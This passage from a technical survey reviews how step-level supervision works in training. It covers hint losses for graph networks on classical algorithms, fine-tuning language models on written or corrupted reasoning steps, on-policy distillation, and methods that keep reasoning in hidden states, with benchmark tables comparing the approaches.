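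Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, kept the hints but no longer trained the network to predict them. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, uses the fact that one step of an algorithm depends on only part of the input. Bubble sort begins by swapping the 2 and the 1 in both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. Similarly, joining a sixth node to node 5 in the five-node graph does not change how the search reaches the first five.

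One method enlarges a training problem without changing the current step. An auxiliary loss then pulls together the hidden representations of the same hint in the original and enlarged problems, and pushes apart those of different hints. This teaches the network to ignore input that doesn't affect the current step, which matters when the test inputs are four times as large as the training inputs.

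The following averages cover the 17 tasks that have scores for every method. The second-to-last method uses its extra loss only on the eight tasks where that loss applies.

| Training method | Average | Heapsort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hint loss | 78.9% | 32.1% |
| No hints | 83.2% | 68.5% |
| No hints, improved network | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| No hints, improved network and loss on equivalent inputs | 91.0% | 98.7% |
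| Hint-ReLIC | 93.0% | 95.2% |

Bevilacqua and colleagues also gave their network reversed pointers, which run from each node to the nodes that point to it. Adding only these to the ordinary hint baseline raised the heapsort score to 49%, so most of the gain came from the new loss. But Hint-ReLIC also trains on enlarged inputs, which someone has to design for each algorithm and which the networks without hints never saw. Its two-point lead over the best version without hints is therefore weak evidence that hints themselves help.

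### Why a hint loss can hurt

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that an algorithm's steps can be a bad procedure for a network to follow. Insertion sort places one item at a time, but a graph network can compare all the items at once. When they examined networks sorting 64 items, the one trained without hints had settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, while the one trained with hints worked through the list more gradually. Extra steps helped the network without hints very little. It scored between 89.7% and 91.1% with four very different step counts.

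The pattern across tasks mostly fits this explanation. Breadth-first search already marks a whole ring of nodes at each step, so its hints suit a parallel network, and scores are above 99% with or without them. Binary search repeatedly halves the list, though a network could compare the target with every item at once, and hints badly hurt performance on this task. In depth-first search, each move depends on the moves before it, and hints raised the score from 34% to 40%. Veličković and colleagues had foreseen the problem and left out steps that a network can do in parallel, such as insertion sort's backward scan for the right slot, but this evidently didn't solve it.

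Another explanation is that errors in the predicted hints accumulate. Insertion sort takes 15 steps for 16 items and 63 steps for 64. If each step is right 99% of the time and no later step repairs a mistake, the whole run is right 86% of the time at the training size of 16 items but only 53% at the test size of 64.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, showed that a network can follow hints without its errors piling up. After every step, their network has to round each node's state to one of a small fixed set, so slight inaccuracies disappear instead of growing. They trained it with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, and it got perfect test scores on several graph algorithms, with test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. They also proved that the learned procedure is correct for any input. Their network also lets each node attend to only one message at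 a time, so the rounding may not be the only reason for these results.

When Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard network on insertion sort, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly fell. The hint loss might have been expected to dominate, since a run of 15 steps contributes 15 hint terms and only one output term. They then applied the output readout early, on 64 lists of 16 items. Half of the lists already came out sorted at step 4, although the real algorithm never finished before step 14.

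That network made little use of its hints. The measurement covers one algorithm and only 1,000 updates, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the balance may change later in training. A hint loss that stays high can still disturb the shared parameters, but there is no good evidence yet that it dominates.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, raised the average on the 30 tasks to 96.64% with a network that keeps a hidden state for every pair of nodes. The figure combines models trained with hints on some tasks and without them on others. Their models without hints average 94.8% on all 30 tasks. Nine of the hint-trained models ran out of memory, which leaves 21 tasks for a comparison:

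| Task | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |
| Shortest paths between all pairs (Floyd–Warshall) | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |
| Average of the 21 tasks | 87.9% | 93.1% |

The averages are not a fair comparison, because predicting hints takes so much memory that the hint-trained networks had 8 layers, while the others had 32 to 80. This makes the six tasks on which hints clearly helped more convincing, since the smaller network did better. Three of those tasks use dynamic programming, in which the algorithm fills a table with the answers to smaller problems and builds the final answer from it.

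*KNARsack* (2025) found a similar benefit on another dynamic programming task, the knapsack problem of packing items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. A network trained in two phases, first to build the table and then to read the solution from it, found exact solutions to 91% of problems of the training size, compared with 39% for a network trained without hints.

The benefit may not extend to larger inputs. When Yu and colleagues tested depth-first search on random graphs of 160 nodes, the network trained with hints scored 26% and the one trained without them scored 61%.

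The best evidence for step targets in 2026 comes from a network built around them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos designed it for insertion sort, and it rounds its states after every step, as in the 2024 work on discrete states. It trained only on lists of 16 items, yet correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items. It needed an auxiliary loss that trains a central node to predict whether the current item has reached its place. Without that loss, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although it still had targets for every item's state and value. The missing information was available to the network, but the other losses didn't train it to use that information. The design also contains much of the algorithm already, including the result of every comparison, so its success is weak evidence about tasks whose algorithm nobody knows.

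A network can reproduce every hint in training and still fail on large graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 copies of a network on breadth-first search, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Six failed on large graphs that were both deep and densely connected, although they had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. On the large graphs, they were exact for a number of steps, then suddenly marked nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them.

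In 99% of the training graphs, every node was within five steps of the start, so the hints hardly constrained what the network did after the fifth step. The failures also depended on an input giving each node's number of neighbours, which was unusually high in the dense graphs. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed all the failures, as did training the same network without that input. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also removed them all by blocking the gradient between steps, so that the loss at one step could no longer adjust the computation of earlier ones. Blocking the gradient did not work in two variants of the network.

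## Training on written reasoning steps

The hints for graph networks come from a program that records every state of an algorithm. No such program exists for most questions people ask language models, but written solutions do, and a language model can train on them directly. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on questions paired with worked solutions.

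### Every token is a target

Suppose the training text for (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 is "3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35, 35 − 6 = 29". The model reads the question and predicts the solution one token at a time, and the loss adds up the cross-entropies:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | question, correct tokens before t)

The 7 and the 35 are therefore step targets, just as 29 is the target for the answer. Fine-tuning on written solutions includes an auxiliary loss on the steps, even without a separate term for it.

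As in the method of Wies and colleagues, there is no λ, and the answer counts for less in longer solutions. Here the word "therefore" also counts as much as the 35. The loss treats only one wording as correct, so it penalizes a model that starts with "4 + 3", even though that step is valid. The loss can fall because the model has learned the arithmetic, the author's phrasing, or some of both.

### How mistakes build up

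This training always gives the model the correct earlier steps, but in use the model has to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the training solutions contain no mistakes, the model gets no practice in noticing a mistake and going back to fix it.

The number of wrong steps in a solution depends on whether the model recovers after its first mistake. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and the model gets a step wrong 0.1% of the time when every earlier step is right. A model that recovers immediately makes 0.1 wrong steps per solution on average, while one that gets every later step wrong makes 4.9. At 200 steps the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so without recovery the number of wrong steps grows much faster than the length of the solution.

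### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, were early to train large language models on written reasoning steps. Transformers do a fixed amount of computation before they give an answer, however hard the question is, so the researchers let the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the target text records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

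They trained models of different sizes on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Models above a certain size solved the task with a scratchpad, but even the largest, with a billion parameters, did not solve it without one. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

Training on written steps did worse than direct prediction when data were scarce. Nye and colleagues also trained a model to predict the output of short Python programs, either directly or after writing a scratchpad that listed each executed line and the values of the variables. With 374 training programs, direct prediction solved 10.3% of the test tasks and the scratchpad method solved 5.1%. After they added 17,000 programs sampled from the model itself, the scratchpad method rose to 17.3% and direct prediction fell to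 5.1%.

In an appendix ablation, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad. Written steps can help by improving the parameters during training, or by letting the model do more computation while it answers. An auxiliary loss is supposed to help only in the first way, and the ablation showed no sign of that benefit for addition.

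The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad preserves earlier results but does not validate the steps between them.

### Rationales as a separate task

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can only help through training. It is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, wrote a short rationale for each training question. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, the rationale might give the room's area as length times width.

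The student gets each question in two versions. One has a prefix that asks for the answer, and the other has a prefix that asks for the rationale. The loss is the general form from the start of this report, with the rationale as the auxiliary task:

L = L(answer) + λ × L(rationale)

In use, the student gets only the prefix for the answer, so it never writes a rationale and costs no more to run. Hsieh and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on answers and with the usual arrangement of rationale and answer in one text. The student was T5, an older Google model, with 220 million parameters:

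| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale and answer in one text | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale as a separate task | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the third tests common sense, and the fourth consists of arithmetic word problems. The separate task helped on all four, but the gain was large only on ANLI. On two of them, putting everything in one text was slightly worse than using no rationales.

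The savings in data were more impressive, as training on an eighth of e-SNLI beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The quality of the rationales also mattered. When a 20-billion-parameter teacher generated them, the gain on SVAMP shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4, though most of the gain on ANLI remained.

So an auxiliary loss on written steps can improve answers that the model gives without writing any steps. This is consistent with the result for addition, because long addition requires computing carries in sequence, and a small model may be unable to compute them all internally. Commonsense questions depend more on the right associations than on long calculation, and training can store those associations in the parameters.

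### Supervision through intermediate questions

*DAIS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) breaks a teacher's rationale into separate questions. It first discards any rationale that is inconsistent or reaches the wrong answer. It then extracts the main steps, usually two to five, from each remaining rationale and turns each step into a question with a short answer. A case about privacy law might yield one question on who is responsible for the data and another on whether the person's consent covers this use.

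Each question becomes a separate training example. Later examples include the earlier questions with their correct answers, so the model learns to draw the second conclusion from the first. Another example contains only the original question and the final answer. The loss applies equally to all the answers, with no λ. At inference, the model sees only the original question.

Wang and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks cover compliance with two European laws, medical exam questions and formal logic. These are average accuracies over the four models:

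| Training | Data protection law (GDPR) | AI Act | Medicine | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.2% | 53.1% | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| Rationale, then answer | 76.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Intermediate questions without earlier answers | 71.4% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| DAIS | 79.9% | 58.9% | 81.5% | 68.4% |

The result in the third row is surprising. The intermediate questions and answers are the same as in DAIS, but the model has to answer each question without the earlier conclusions it depends on, and this did more harm than good. Similarly, in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiment, the step loss helped only once the network received the correct earlier steps.

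The comparison isn't matched for computation, because DAIS turns each problem into several training examples, so the model trains on more text than it would with answers alone. But Wang and colleagues also ran a control with matched target lengths, and DAIS beat it in all four cases tested, by 0.3 to 5.8 points.

### Scrambled and swapped steps

If written steps help because they provide feedback on reasoning, corrupting them should remove the benefit. Two groups have tested this, and the benefit often remained.

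Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on rationales for commonsense questions, with the rationale either before or after the answer. A model trained to write the rationale afterwards can stop once it has answered, so any benefit must come from training. They also shuffled the words of the rationales, or kept only some of them. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the results were:

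| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then the 15 most influential tokens of the rationale | 74.2% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8% |

When the reasoning was placed after the answer, its word order hardly mattered. Training on a list of 15 tokens worked as well as training on the whole argument, and shuffling the list made little difference. Since shuffled words don't form an argument, this training signal can't be teaching the model to reason step by step.

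The content still mattered, because words that only resembled the answer gave no benefit. The useful tokens connected the question to its answer, such as "strength" and "throw" for a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster. This is an auxiliary loss of the kind Caruana studied, in which an extra output pushes the network towards useful features. It is better described as feedback on the relevant concepts than as feedback on reasoning.

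When the rationale comes before the answer, its word order matters. Shuffling the words in the training rationales cut accuracy to about half that of training on answers alone. A model trained this way has to generate incoherent text and then base its answer on it.

A more radical experiment replaced each problem's steps with those of a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The written steps were the record of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each square it considered and that square's estimated distance to the goal. In the "swapped" training set, each maze kept its correct path but had another maze's search record.

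They did this with a new model of about 380 million parameters, trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes, and with Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from large amounts of text and which they fine-tuned on 50,000. Both trained on mazes without loops. The table gives the share of valid paths on new mazes of the same type, on mazes with longer corridors, and on cave-like mazes with open spaces:

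| Model and training text | Same type | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| New model, correct steps | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| New model, swapped steps | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct steps | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped steps | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the new model, steps from the wrong maze worked as well as steps from the right one. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained it on mazes that can have loops, it scored 89% on mazes of the same type with swapped steps and 56% with the right ones. A second run with different starting weights gave a similar result. They conclude that the benefit of written steps doesn't depend on their meaning. Several of them also argue in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) that researchers should stop describing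 such text as "reasoning" or "thinking".

The new model went from 10% to 83% with steps that had nothing to do with the problem, so an improvement over training on answers alone is not evidence that a model has received feedback on its reasoning. The improvement may come from the extra tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, or from general practice with text about mazes. An experiment needs a control with the wrong steps to show that the content of the steps matters.

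The best reply is that the content does matter in several experiments that have such a control. One of them is Valmeekam and colleagues' own. In Qwen3-8B, correct steps beat swapped steps on every type of maze they tested, and by 23 points on the mazes with long corridors. Swapped steps brought essentially no gain over training on the path alone. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those for the new model, but on the question of content they point the other way. (Correct steps still did worse than no steps in the caves, so they are not a safe choice everywhere.)

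Wang and colleagues also ran a control of this kind, keeping the format of DAIS but replacing the earlier answers with mismatched ones. Accuracy for one model on the AI Act fell from 48.6% to 40.0%, slightly below the result of training on answers alone. Intact DAIS was more accurate than this control in all four cases, though the smallest margin was 1.5 points. Some of the paper's figures are also questionable, since another control scores 75.0% in the main results but 57.4% in this comparison, for what appears to be the same setting.

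The parity results earlier in this report also support the reply. Steps copied from another string contain no information about which input bits are in the hidden subset, so they could not have made the task learnable.

Error accumulation is a plausible reason that correct steps had no advantage in the new model. A model trained on correct steps has to carry out a search over thousands of tokens, and its path depends on the result. In about a third of its attempts, the first error that a checking program found was malformed text, compared with between 4% and 10% with swapped steps. A model trained on swapped steps has an easier task, because any typical-looking record will do and it can learn to ignore the record when it writes the path.

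Accuracy also fell on mazes that needed longer records. In a smaller run, a model trained on correct records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range but only 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500, probably in part because it had not trained on records that long.

A loss on written steps can provide feedback on reasoning if the model can carry out the steps and its answer depends on them. Often the loss provides only extra practice or extra room to compute, and the accuracy figures look the same either way.

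### Scoring the model's own steps

None of these methods removes exposure bias from written solutions, because the model still trains on someone else's text. As with the graph networks, one remedy is to let the model continue from its own steps during training. *Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) does this for tasks with one intermediate step. To classify a scientific abstract, the model first predicts the broad field, then uses that prediction, even if it is wrong, to predict the narrower area. The field prediction has its own weighted loss.

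On-policy distillation does something similar for whole solutions. "On-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning and means that the training text comes from the model itself. The student writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The penalty for a token is

log p(student) − log p(teacher)

where both probabilities depend on the question and on everything the student has written so far. Averaged over the student's own texts, this is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero if student and teacher always assign the same probabilities. Suppose that the student gets the multiplication wrong in the familiar sum:

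| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| 30 in 7 × 5 = 30 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 6.21 |
| 24 in 30 − 6 = 24 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The penalty falls almost entirely on the 30. The final answer, 24, is wrong but gets no penalty because it follows from 30. A reward based on the final answer would have penalized the whole attempt, including the correct addition.

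*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, describes a student model that was asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, not to the wrong final answer.

Thinking Machines Lab scores only the tokens that the student wrote, so, as with rewards, training can reinforce the 35 only if the student writes it. Developers therefore usually begin with ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, which gives the student some chance of writing the right tokens, and then switch to training on the student's own solutions. Alibaba used these two phases for the smaller Qwen3 models and, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for later models that also process images.

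### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and a GPU hour is an hour of work by one AI chip:

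| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation reached higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. This suggests that distillation taught the model a few solutions it would hardly ever have found alone, though the difference is only one problem on a 30-problem exam.

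Thinking Machines Lab repeated the exercise with its own software. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher solutions brought a model of the same size to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. The company did not run the longer fine-tuning for comparison, but estimates by extrapolation that it would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. Only the higher figure includes the computation used to generate the teacher's solutions.

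In a more controlled test, the company improved a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation in total. The student roughly matched the teacher on AIME even when it trained on a single calculus question, which it attempted 5,120 times.

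These figures leave out the cost of training the teacher, which in the controlled test the company had already produced with reinforcement learning. The experiment measures the cost of transferring a skill from one model to another when every token gets a score. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut once someone has found them. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger teacher to distill from.

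The penalty also measures disagreement with the teacher rather than error, so the student is penalised for a correct statement when the teacher is wrong. Because each token's score ignores what comes later, the method has no direct way to favour an unusual step that improves the final result. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises newer work that found the token-by-token score surprisingly brittle on long outputs, where small errors can build up more.

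### A model as its own teacher

In 2026 researchers began using one model as both teacher and student. As the student, the model gets only the question and writes an attempt. As the teacher, it also gets extra information, such as the correct answer or a reference solution. Training reduces the difference between the teacher's and student's token probabilities on that attempt.

In the familiar sum, the model might give the wrong answer, 30, a probability of 0.5 on its own but only 0.01 when shown the worked solution. The penalty of 3.9 then comes from a model that is no better at arithmetic than the student. The method relies on a solution being easier to follow than to find. Hübotter and colleagues (2026) proposed a version in which the extra information is feedback on the attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result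 would give the attempt a zero and ignore the message.

This gives developers without a stronger model a way to get step-by-step feedback, provided their own model can use the extra information. If it can't follow the reference solution or understand the error message, its probabilities barely change and the student learns almost nothing. A teacher that has the answer may also give low probabilities to tokens that begin a check or try another approach, because it doesn't need them. Training could then make the student less likely to check its work or try alternatives, which it still needs to do.

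## Supervising reasoning that stays in hidden states

A language model that writes out its steps has to run once for every token, so long solutions are slow and take a lot of compute. Latent reasoning avoids this by keeping the steps in hidden states, but people can't read them directly. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "implicit chain of thought" for reasoning by a model that sees written steps in training but doesn't produce any in use.

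Written solutions supply the correct text of each step but not the correct hidden state, so developers have to choose a target for the hidden state or connect it to the text in some other way.

### Training on the answer alone

One could give a model extra positions for hidden steps, train it on answers, and hope it learns to use those positions. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They used a training set that GPT-4 had enlarged to 385,000 problems. The model had already learned to solve such problems in writing. With six hidden steps it solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 18.7% without hidden steps and 43.1% with written ones.

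A larger model did not help. With a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, the three scores were 33.8%, 33.0% and 60.2%.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much of the answer loss's gradient reached each hidden step. Most of it went to the first step, so training hardly changed what the later steps computed. The hidden states also drifted away from the region that the written steps occupy. The answer loss doesn't prevent this because it doesn't tie any hidden state to a particular step.

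Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a similar difficulty with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that replace the written steps. A transformer can use these positions for hidden computation, but it learns to do so only with step-level supervision.

### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng and colleagues' 2023 method takes its targets from a teacher model that writes out its steps. The teacher produces a hidden state at every layer for every token it writes. The method selects one per layer, taking each successive layer's state from a later point in the written solution, so that the last layer's state comes from near the end.

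A student model first learns to produce the answer from these selected states. A third network, the emulator, then learns to predict them from the question alone:

loss = Σ over layers l of ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²

Here z_l is the teacher's hidden state and ẑ_l is the emulator's prediction. Finally, the emulator and the student train together on answers only, so their internal procedure can come to differ from the teacher's. After this training, only the emulator and the student are needed.

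With a medium-sized GPT-2, this raised accuracy on multiplying two five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%. On GSM8K the method reached 22%.

The squared distance is a poor loss when a problem has several correct routes. If some solutions contain 30 + 25 and others 25 + 30, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of two hidden states, which may not represent either route. For GSM8K, Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator predict several candidate states and trained it to choose among them, with the token from the written solution as the target.

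### Removing the written steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and the emulator. They start with a model that writes out its steps, delete the first few tokens of every training solution, train the model further, and repeat until only the answers are left. Once s of the m step tokens are gone, the loss is

loss = −log p(step tokens s + 1 to m, answer | question)

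The finished model is an ordinary language model with no added parts.

Deleting reasoning steps from the beginning keeps the later steps as targets. After "3 + 4 = 7" is deleted, the model still has to write "7 × 5 = 35", so it must work out the 7 internally. Deleting from the end did much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model then has to fit the missing work into the few positions just before the answer.

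The smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and ran 11 times faster than a model that wrote out the steps. The same GPT-2 trained directly on answers scored 0%. A typical solution had 246 step tokens, and training removed eight per epoch (one pass through the training data), so removing them all took about 31 epochs.

Nye and colleagues may have found no lasting benefit from scratchpads because they switched their models to direct answers all at once. When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight, training on seven-digit numbers also failed. Even at eight tokens per epoch, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded and another failed, though the two differed only in their random seed.

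Gradual removal recovered much less of the benefit of written steps on word problems. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 38% with direct training, 51% with gradual removal and 68% with written steps. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 28%, 31% and 74%.

### Feeding hidden states back as inputs

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model compute for longer before it answers. The model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of turning it into a word, so each hidden step is another pass through all its layers. Hao and colleagues report that one hidden state can hold several possible next steps at once, and that Coconut beat written reasoning steps on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

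Training replaces the written steps with hidden ones, starting from the first. After k replacements, the loss in the notation of Chen and colleagues is

loss = −Σ over j > k of log p(S_j | question, hidden steps 1 to k, written steps k + 1 to j − 1)

where S_j is the text of step j and the answer counts as the last step. In use, the model takes a fixed number of hidden steps and then writes the answer.

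Until the final stage of training, Coconut is supervised on the remaining written steps as well as the answer. Later papers often describe it as supervised on the answer only, which is true only of the final stage.

CODI, a method from 2025, combines hidden inputs with a teacher that writes out its reasoning steps. The student learns to give the correct answer and to match the teacher's hidden states at selected points in the reasoning (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

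### Recovering the text of each step

Coconut can fail when trained with more hidden steps. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 with one to five hidden steps. Accuracy generally rose up to four steps, but fell to 12.5% in a run with five. The hidden states in that run had become almost identical, with an average distance of 4.21 between them, compared with 28.34 in a normal five-step run. Translated into tokens, they contained numbers but hardly any operators, so a state might indicate 7 and 5 but not whether to add or multiply them.

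One proposed explanation for the collapse is the lack of supervision for individual steps. Without that supervision, collapse is possible but not certain, since a run with five hidden steps could also go well.

Their remedy is a second language model, the decoder, with the same architecture as the main one. It receives the hidden state z_k, but not the question, and has to produce the text of step k:

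step loss = −Σ over k, t of log p(token t of step k | z_k, earlier tokens of step k)

Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the answer loss. Developers discard the decoder afterwards, so the model runs as fast as before. With this loss the average distance between the hidden states rose to 32.81, and training stayed stable with eight hidden steps. These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
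|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | – | – | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | – | – | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder added 8 to 9 points to Coconut but at most 3.4 to CODI, whose hidden states already had a teacher to follow.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama with CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but larger decoders lowered it, to 50.4% with 3 billion parameters and 50.0% with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder copied from the main model can more easily interpret that model's hidden states.

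The loss can also be low when the hidden state doesn't contain the step's result. During training the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens of the step, so once it has "7 × 5 =" it can calculate the 35 itself. The model can therefore avoid most of the loss by storing only which operation comes next in the hidden state.

### Predicting the next step or retaining the current one

After the first replacement in the earlier sum, Coconut's loss trains the hidden state to help predict the next step, "7 × 5 = 35", while the decoder's loss trains it to retain the step it stands for, "3 + 4 = 7". Chen and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together, again with GPT-2 on GSM8K.

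They tried a second way of making a hidden state retain its step, which pulls the state towards the average embedding of the step's tokens. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

| Signal for the hidden steps, besides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Retain the step (decoder) | 18.2% |
| Retain the step (average embedding) | 13.1% |
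| Predict the next steps | 31.2% |
| Predict the next steps and retain the step (average embedding) | 23.2% |
| Predict the next steps and retain the step (decoder) | 34.9% |
| The same, with two hidden states per step | 39.1% |
| Written steps instead of hidden ones | 43.1% |

Predicting what comes next added 13 points on its own, while the decoder added nothing on its own and 3.7 points in combination. The gradual schedule doesn't explain the difference, because a model that was given hidden steps gradually but never had written steps as targets reached only 18.7%.

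According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed because the model learned to store enough information for the decoder in each hidden state but still bypassed most of those states when computing the answer. They report a gain of up to 7.9 points from the decoder, but that figure compares two hidden states per step with one, so part of the gain may come from the extra capacity.

The average embedding is a poor target because it ignores word order, so the steps "35 − 6" and "6 − 35" have the same average. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the correct averages as input, it reached only 41.2%, less than a model that had to write the steps itself.

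Resetting the optimizer at each training stage mattered more than the decoder did. The optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these go out of date each time another written step is removed. Without the reset, accuracy from predicting the next steps fell from 31.2% to 24.7%. Deng and colleagues had needed the same reset when they deleted written tokens.

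On ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, a model whose hidden steps were trained to predict the next written steps scored 97.4%. A model that wrote out its steps scored 80.8%, and models trained only on answers scored 78.6%, with or without hidden steps.

*CoLT* (2026), a method for models that also process images, applies prediction to the hidden states themselves. A small network f predicts each hidden state h_{k+1} from the one before it:

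loss = average over k of (1 − cos(f(h_k), h_{k+1}))

The cosine is 1 when the prediction points in the same direction as the real state. This loss could fall to zero if all the hidden states were identical, which is the collapse that Wei and colleagues observed. CoLT therefore blocks the gradient from changing the target state, and it keeps decoder losses to tie the states to the text.

### Supervising whole blocks in a looped model

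Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT compute one hidden step after another. LOTUS, the looped model of Fan and colleagues, works on all of them at once. It places six blocks of 25 positions between the question and the answer, one block per step, and passes them through the same layers six times. After the last pass, the model's ordinary output layer predicts one token of the written step from each position:

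step loss = −(1/N) × Σ over i, j of log p(T_ij | h_ij)

T_ij is token j of step i, h_ij is the hidden state at its position, and N is the number of step tokens. The weight λ on this loss is 0.05. The output layer doesn't see the earlier tokens of the step, so the hidden state at the position for the 35 has to contain the 35. This removes the gap in SIM-CoT's loss. At inference, the model still makes all six passes.

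Fan and colleagues compared this direct readout with a SIM-CoT-style decoder, and reading at each pass with reading only after the last. In all four versions the targets were steps, unlike in looped models that train every pass on the final answer. These are the GSM8K scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama:

| Readout | At each pass | After the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output layer | 68.2% | 70.0% |
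| Separate decoder | 69.9% | 68.4% |

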